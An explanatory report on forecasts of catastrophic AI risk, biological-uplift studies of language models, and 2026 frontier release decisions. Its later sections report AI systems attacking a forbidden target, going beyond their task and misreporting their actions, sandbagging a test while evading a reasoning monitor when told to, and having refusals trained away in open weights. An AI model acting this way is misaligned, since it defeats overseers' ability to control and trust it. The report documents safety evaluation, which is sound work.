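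Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within about two years. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 paper by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The tournament, however, asked about events up to 78 years ahead.

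The success of the no-change rule suggests why skill on near-term questions may not carry over to forecasts of extinction. A forecaster who assumes that nothing dramatic will happen is right on most near-term questions. She will also give a low estimate of extinction from AI whether or not the danger is real, so her record doesn't help determine whether it is.

Forecasters could learn more about their skill with small probabilities from a large set of rare events that resolve soon. Suppose one person gives each of 100 independent events a 3 percent chance, and another gives each 0.38 percent. If none of them happens, the evidence favours the lower estimates by about 14 to 1. Using that result to judge their AI forecasts would still require assuming that skill at predicting, say, rare industrial accidents applies to AI.

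Karger says nobody yet knows a reliable way to get people to state very small probabilities. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that when the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee replied that he expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views, but he did not know how much smaller.

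Not all good forecasters gave the low number. Another commenter observed that Samotsvety, a forecasting team, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, had both done very well in Alexander's forecasting contests but gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that this was a small sample and that he shared their concern.

Even an accurate low estimate might not justify removing precautions. Teams' reasons for low estimates included predictions that regulation would reduce the risk, that safety research would grow, and that people would not hand critical systems to AI because it would seem too risky. A government that dropped its regulations because the estimate was low would remove one of the reasons for it. The superforecasters still gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats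 to humanity.

Whether their estimate is low enough also depends on the threshold. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and AI experts put it at 6 percent. If these figures are treated as the risk of launching superintelligence, both are below the 11 percent threshold for people now alive in the earlier example from Bostrom's model, but above the 0.5 percent threshold that counts future generations. Under the 0.5 percent threshold, the superforecasters' estimate would justify waiting about 3.5 years and the experts' about 12.5. With either threshold, a government would reach the same decision about whether to wait, regardless of which group's estimate it used.

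### Discounting forecasters who missed AI progress

Superforecasters badly underestimated AI. That error is a reason to raise their estimates, but it doesn't justify the opposite argument, that nobody should trust them when they say AI is safe.

The institute's question about AGI gives some idea of how much to raise the superforecasters' risk estimates. Those who answered it had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225 percent. When asked to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, they raised this to 1 percent, still a sixth of the AI experts' figure. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what very capable AI would do, which the four benchmark questions did not test.

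The correction could be larger if AGI comes well before 2070, because people would have less time to prepare. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the institute asked a few participants if they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't. Over roughly the same period, Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 percent. Alexander calculated that if superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, it would have reached about 5 percent, though he doubted that faster progress would change their minds that much.

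The tournament made Alexander slightly less worried. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, and after much thought about whether to defer to the participants, he lowered it to between 20 and 25 percent. He would not go lower because many of the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, seemed weak to him.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he has, it will be further evidence that superforecasters expected AI to develop too slowly, but it won't show how dangerous AGI is.

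### The institute's 2026 surveys

In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the questions too.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians as 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months to go, the panel had probably underestimated progress again. Superforecasters had been catching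 up, however, and between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 they raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the next survey, which used the tournament's definition of catastrophe and asked about two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later survey about AI's benefits.

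| Experts' median forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Either side of the debate over the pace of AI development could cite this table. A catastrophe would kill more than 800 million of today's 8 billion people, so 8 extra percentage points of risk amount to at least 64 million expected deaths by 2100. If the gap in deaths from the three diseases stayed the same from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would prevent about 57 million deaths. These totals leave out longer lives, which would greatly increase the benefits, and future generations, which would greatly increase the harm.

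The table also doesn't show how the risk would change if a government deliberately slowed AI. Progress might be slow because of a recession or a technical obstacle, and the risk then could differ from the risk under an enforced pause. Some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed 10 percent of humanity, so these figures also reflect some expected restraint.

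The 2026 experts' estimates, even for rapid progress, are below the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022. Experts may not have become less worried, because the institute asked different people each time. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts and 9 percent of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement work on risks from AI.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70 percent chance, compared with the experts' 62 percent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, it had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Forecasters may therefore have an outcome to learn from within a few years, although a failure in a power grid, for example, would be weak evidence about whether AI could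 kill a tenth of humanity.

### How good AI forecasters are

AI systems have quickly come to forecast near-term events about as well as the best people. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses up to May, still found that a team of professionals had beaten a team of the best bots in every comparison. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, its benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

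These results need some caution. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares the cups to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests. ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters who answered different questions in 2024, adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that some superforecasters thought an AI might eventually pass the mark by luck, since the institute tests so many systems. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison.

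None of these contests scores forecasts of anything like catastrophic risk. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices and conflict records, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment says that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and have plenty of data, while the long-range ones that need more judgement are still open. AI forecasters will answer long-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes it read sources, listed the obstacles and answered 7 percent. Its reasons were sensible, but nobody can score the answer until 2040.

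The methods that win these contests may even make AI forecasters less useful for small probabilities. Metaculus found that 38 percent of the winning bots in one tournament limited how close their forecasts could get to 0 or 100 percent, and that these bots tended to score higher than the other winners. The limit protects a bot from large scoring penalties when it misreads a question. But a bot that never went below 2 percent, for example, could not report the difference between a 1 percent risk and a 0.01 percent risk.

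Finnveden's idea of testing a model that has only old data could cover longer forecasting periods, but it is hard to keep later information out. The Metaculus synthesis casts doubt on earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because most came from such tests and later information could have leaked into them. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't work well. A test without leaks could show whether AI judges rare events well over ten or twenty years, but the historical record contains no AI catastrophe to test it on.

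A government choosing how fast to let AI develop needs conditional forecasts, which here means estimates of the risk under each policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting and would improve gradually. They are working on a benchmark to measure this ability.

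## Estimates of biological risk from language models, 2024 to 2026

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe, but researchers can test some of the steps that might lead to one. For example, they have tested the concern that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will help people with little training make biological weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public, but attackers may have lacked the skill to use it, and a chatbot that answers questions at any hour might teach them.

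Biological attacks have been rare and mostly unsuccessful. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, count 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Those 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each. Mouton, Lucas and Guest write that one attempt by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed because the cult did not understand the bacterium it was using.

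Researchers in this field measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. They don't estimate the chance of an attack. The comparison group works without the AI system but usually has the internet, so low uplift can mean that the model is unhelpful or that search engines are already quite helpful.

### The first controlled studies

Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a study in January 2024 in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model (a different one for each). The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

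The teams with models scored 3.30 on average and the teams without them 3.52, a difference well within chance (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about two times in three). No plan was good enough to carry out. But with only 12 teams, the result is also consistent with models improving a plan by about 0.8 points or worsening it by about 1.2. (This is a rough 95 percent interval, calculated from the report's own figures.)

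The people in a team mattered more than the model. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans, although both had a model. A third extra team, skilled at bypassing models' restrictions, produced the best plan, but mainly because its members read scientific papers. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the study partly measured how well that model's safeguards worked and was a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a model with its safeguards removed.

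OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out in the same month. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and asked them to answer five written tasks within five hours. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, participants with GPT-4 averaged higher than those without it, by 0.88 points among biologists and 0.25 among students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the sample was so small that only a very large difference could have been.

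OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most. RAND had concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. Its public conclusion was that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this might overstate the results, since the teams in the study had only written plans.

RAND and OpenAI had similar evidence, and neither had found a significant effect. RAND took this as a sign that models added little. OpenAI thought that GPT-4 might be helping experts, and warned against relying on statistical significance alone. A small study that finds no significant effect should change people's estimates little, so a company's response depends largely on what it does by default when it is uncertain.

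### Precautions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's policy sets danger thresholds, including one for help with biological weapons. It requires ASL-3 safeguards when a model reaches that threshold, or when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below the threshold.

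Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether that model needed them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was dangerous, but that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out".

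The main new safeguard was classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with weapons. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model, since a thief could run it without the classifiers. The classifiers used moderate extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer for its user. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has High biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological threat. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report of test results and risk judgements published with the model, said there was no definitive evidence that it could do this. OpenAI treated the model's capability as High anyway, as a precaution.

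Some test results were worrying. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent got four of ten hard biology questions right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions are too few to measure much, and answering them is very different from making anything. An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In August OpenAI put its reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same category for the same reason.

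It makes sense to act on a risk that nobody can confirm if the precaution costs little. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that safeguards cost 1 unit to run and would prevent half of the attacks made with the model's help, and that an attack would cost 10,000 units. The safeguards would be worth running if the chance of such an attack were above 0.02 percent. The 2024 studies were too small to bring a worried person's estimate below that level.

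But both companies released their models, adding safeguards because they were uncertain about the risk. Safeguards can also make a company readier to release its next model. Anthropic, for example, said it acted early partly so that it could develop and test the protections before it needed them.

### OpenAI's study before publishing gpt-oss

Classifiers work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. OpenAI could not withdraw the models or add safeguards later, so it needed to know before release what an attacker might turn them into.

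Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Then they trained it on biology questions with access to a web browser, using material that included published biology tests, expert data, and laboratory protocols into which they had put mistakes for the model to find. Similar extra training for cyberattacks helped little.

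OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. On four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

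OpenAI also asked whether publishing the weights would give attackers much that they lacked. Other companies had already published strong models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models came close to the altered gpt-oss, although Wallace and colleagues had not given them any extra training. The same training would presumably have improved their results and made the added risk from gpt-oss look smaller.

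Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. They don't say what OpenAI would have done without the results, but the results clearly made an irreversible step easier to justify. If the altered model had reached High, OpenAI would have had trouble justifying publication under its own policy, because anyone who downloaded the model could have removed its safeguards.

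The conclusion depends on the assumptions that o3 really was below High, which OpenAI had decided without a laboratory trial of novices, and that the team got nearly everything out of gpt-oss that an attacker could. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the second assumption. Their training data were small in scale, they gave the model only simple tools, and they didn't try training it on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

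Better tools might increase a model's biological risk considerably. OpenAI put ChatGPT agent, which belonged to the same family of models as o3, in the High category 19 days before it published gpt-oss. ChatGPT agent combined o3's kind of reasoning with a browser, a terminal and access to other services. Outsiders could also build more elaborate tools for gpt-oss, and a developer that had tested the model with simple tools could not then withdraw it.

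Judging each model against those already available can also miss risk that accumulates over time. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, but after ten releases the best score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider the total risk as well as the amount each release adds.

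Wallace and colleagues found weaknesses in the safeguards on gpt-oss, an open model. They reduced its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable in general. OpenAI had also roughly halved the data from several biology sources in the model's original training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. The case for publishing gpt-oss therefore depended on its limited ability and would not apply to a more capable model. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

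### The laboratory trial

Written tests don't measure whether a novice could do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers.

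Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people with models did so, and five without.

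| Share of novices succeeding | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4 percent | 18.8 percent |
| Core tasks, as experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0 percent | 12.0 percent |
| Core tasks, result | 5.2 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7 percent | 62.5 percent |

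The trial clearly shows that nearly all novices fail within eight weeks, with or without a model. Four of the 77 people with a model completed the core tasks. If models had raised the success rate to 27 percent, about 21 would have done so, and a result as low as four would have been almost impossible. The superforecasters, who had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, were among those who overestimated what novices would do with AI.

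The study's estimate of uplift is much less precise. Only nine people finished, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison considerably. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If the true rate without models is 6.6 percent, the true rate with them could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

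Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Those figures show how far the main result should move anyone. Someone who thought beforehand that no effect and a doubling were equally likely should now favour no effect by about 60 to 40. Someone choosing between no effect and a tripling should favour no effect by about 78 to 22. (Both figures assume that the test gives a false alarm one time in 20, and use only the fact that the result was not significant.)

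Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI help multiplied novices' success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (a quarter less likely to succeed) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). The estimated chance that AI help increased success was 86 percent. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing that the planned one was too weak, so it deserves less weight than a planned one with the same result.

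Other results also suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with models lost confidence in them during the trial, while people without them grew surer that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show novices what healthy cells look like.

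Whether a 1.4-fold uplift is dangerous depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the chance of a very large attack without AI is 0.1 percent a year and that uplift multiplies it directly. Multiplying by 1.42 adds about 0.04 percentage points a year, and by 2.62 about 0.16. Even the smaller addition might justify classifiers, but only someone with a very high estimate of the starting risk would see either uplift as a reason to stop building models. Hong and colleagues point out that there is no agreed threshold for meaningful uplift to a novice.

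The trial was also easier than a real attack, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately. In other ways it may have understated the danger. An attacker might get more out of a model than students with four hours of training, 40 percent of whom never showed the model a photograph of their work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial. This funding recalls Chargaff's objection to funders judging their own field, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered it beforehand and blinded the assessors.

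### Different models and different users

The trial lowered estimates of risk compared with the written tests, on which the leading models had been beating experts. Around the same time, however, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND published their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, the year after its own reassuring study. Both findings could be right, because a model may give correct guidance that a novice cannot follow.

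In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

This doesn't contradict the trial, which tested novices with models about a year older. A group with money and trained staff could check a model's suggestions and ask better questions, which Hong and colleagues give as one reason models might help experts more than novices. OpenAI's 2024 study provides weak evidence of the same pattern. Biologists gained more than three times as much as students, but neither gain was statistically significant and the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. If the pattern is real, trials of novices will tend to understate the danger from skilled groups,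 although there are far fewer skilled groups than novices.

No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models. Until someone runs one, people must either extrapolate from mid-2025 models or rely on developers' judgement of their own products.

### Acting on a low finding

Findings of low risk have affected how companies treat new models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, it kept Sonnet 4, the weaker model, under its lighter safeguards because of the test results. OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because of its own test results. Both companies would have restricted these models more if the results had been worse.

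Examples of companies removing an existing safeguard after a reassuring result are harder to find. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. The laboratory trial might have given it a reason, since Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use. But a trial that couldn't exclude a 2.6-fold uplift was weak grounds for removing a precaution that imposed little burden. And by the time Hong and colleagues published, in February 2026, Opus 4 was nine months old and Anthropic had newer models to worry about.

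A finding of low biological risk applies only to the models tested, with the tools and users in the test, and may not hold for the next model. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be below its threshold for stricter safeguards in February 2025, but in May it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that threshold. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biological capability in April 2025, but treated ChatGPT agent as High in July.

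Better measurement can make the problem worse, because the most realistic tests take longest. A set of written questions takes hours to run on a new model, but it measures something only loosely related to the danger. The laboratory trial was a much closer measure, but the models changed during it. Participants got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results appeared six months after the trial ended.

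Hong and colleagues argue that policy on biological risk should rest on continuous testing of people in real laboratories. Such testing would be expensive. If the success rate without models stayed at 6.6 percent, the standard formula for comparing two rates implies that a trial would need about 870 novices to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. That is nearly six times as many as took part in 2025, and researchers would have to recruit that many again for each new generation of models.

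## Release decisions on frontier models in 2026

A trial with hundreds of novices takes too long to help decide whether to release a model, so developers rely on tests they can finish in days or weeks. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made three release decisions in under four weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its strongest hacking functions to a few testers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In all three cases the developer tested its own model, judged the results by its own standard and decided for itself, although outsiders also tested the two models that were released.

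| Model | What the developer measured | Standard | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws; respect for restrictions | OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards | Critical; fewer violations than the previous model | Released on 3 September, with the strongest cyber functions held back |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Help with weapons; skill at AI research; conduct in simulated scenarios | Anthropic's capability thresholds, and a judgement of misalignment risk in words | Below the thresholds for novel weapons and faster AI research; risk "low" | Released on 22 September |
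| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staying within its authorised task; reporting truthfully on its work | OpenAI's internal bar for safety and alignment | Worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety tests | Shelved on 28 September |

### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did, and *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence.

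Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, disclosed only that summer, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

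Such results are hard to dispute, because one working attack proves that the model can carry one out. OpenAI had no finding this strong for biological weapons in 2025, when it applied safeguards because it could not rule out the danger.

The Critical level required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards during development and before release, but not to withhold the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that can halt unauthorised activity. It gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber functions and planned to give more defenders access later. Everyone else got a model that was meant to refuse such work.

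OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra might attack someone without being asked. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI therefore gave Astra the hardest tasks from the same test and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55 percent of runs and Astra never did.

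In a larger exercise, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last step, had Astra take that step, and used another AI system to simulate the computer's responses. A monitor then rated Astra's conduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, and level 4 means conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and Sol 73 times, and it flagged neither at level 4.

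OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra writes down less of its reasoning and can control what it writes. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor that read their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11 percent of the time. OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this unprompted. Astra also scored below OpenAI's High threshold for improving AI systems, but that score is little evidence of its actual ability unless the model was trying.

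### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts the model above the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and below its threshold for novel ones. The AI research threshold concerns a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI, and Anthropic's internal measures did not show one. The company released the model with the biological safeguards it already used on its strongest models and with strict cyber safeguards that it intends to loosen later.

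In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a qualification that the risk was still higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, which came out in the spring. Anthropic judged the risk for Opus 5.5 to be "low".

Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so Opus 5.5 was not the cause. The company said it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. After raising the estimate, it released Fable 5.1 and, three weeks later, Opus 5.5, which did better than any earlier model on its main alignment test. Nobody can tell from the two labels how much the estimate rose. If "very low" meant one chance in 10,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000 (both made-up figures), the estimate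 rose tenfold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the reasoning behind "low" into separate claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment in everything a model does is very unlikely. It considers itself only "somewhat likely" to contain such severe misalignment, so the conclusion depends heavily on the claim that it is absent. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. It lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

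### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company has published far less about this model than about GPT-6 Astra, and most of what is known comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. The model sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission and did not always report its actions accurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

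According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up before finishing a hard task. Jain described the difficulty of getting an agent to push through obstacles without overstepping its limits. OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

All three models had got worse in some way. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Opus 5.5, when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits and misreported its work. The companies treated only the last as a reason to refuse release. That choice is defensible because a separate classifier can block a malicious request, while a user has little protection against an agent that misdescribes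 what it did. But people had to decide which findings mattered most, and another team could have put monitoring first and held back GPT-6 Astra instead.

The same company released one model and refused to release the next within a month. This is also some evidence that the tests can change a decision, because every model would pass if the tests were only for show.

### How much a clean result proves

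Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $p$ each time it runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the statistical rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 300 runs without misbehavior, the upper bound on the misbehavior rate is 1 percent, because a model that misbehaves in 1 of every 100 runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without misbehaving.

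| Clean runs | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 percent | 1,500 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055 percent | 55 |
| 3 million | 0.0001 percent | 1 |

The third row fits OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, which produced no flag at level 4. The second row matches the size of Anthropic's main alignment test. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts that test at roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic claims the best scores so far, not a perfect record, so the second row shows the most that a test of that size could establish.

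Even these bounds are too low, because the scenarios in a test are rarely independent. If 2,000 scenarios were variations on 50 situations, and the model always behaved the same way within each situation, they would provide about as much evidence as 50 runs, and the bound would be 6 percent. OpenAI's bound would also double if its monitor missed half of the level 4 conduct.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how much harm a failure does. If each failure cost $1,000 to fix, 55 failures per million tasks would add about 6 cents per task, which almost any business would accept. A company that can withdraw a model will also learn from small failures while the model is in use. The same bound isn't reassuring for failures that nobody can fix.

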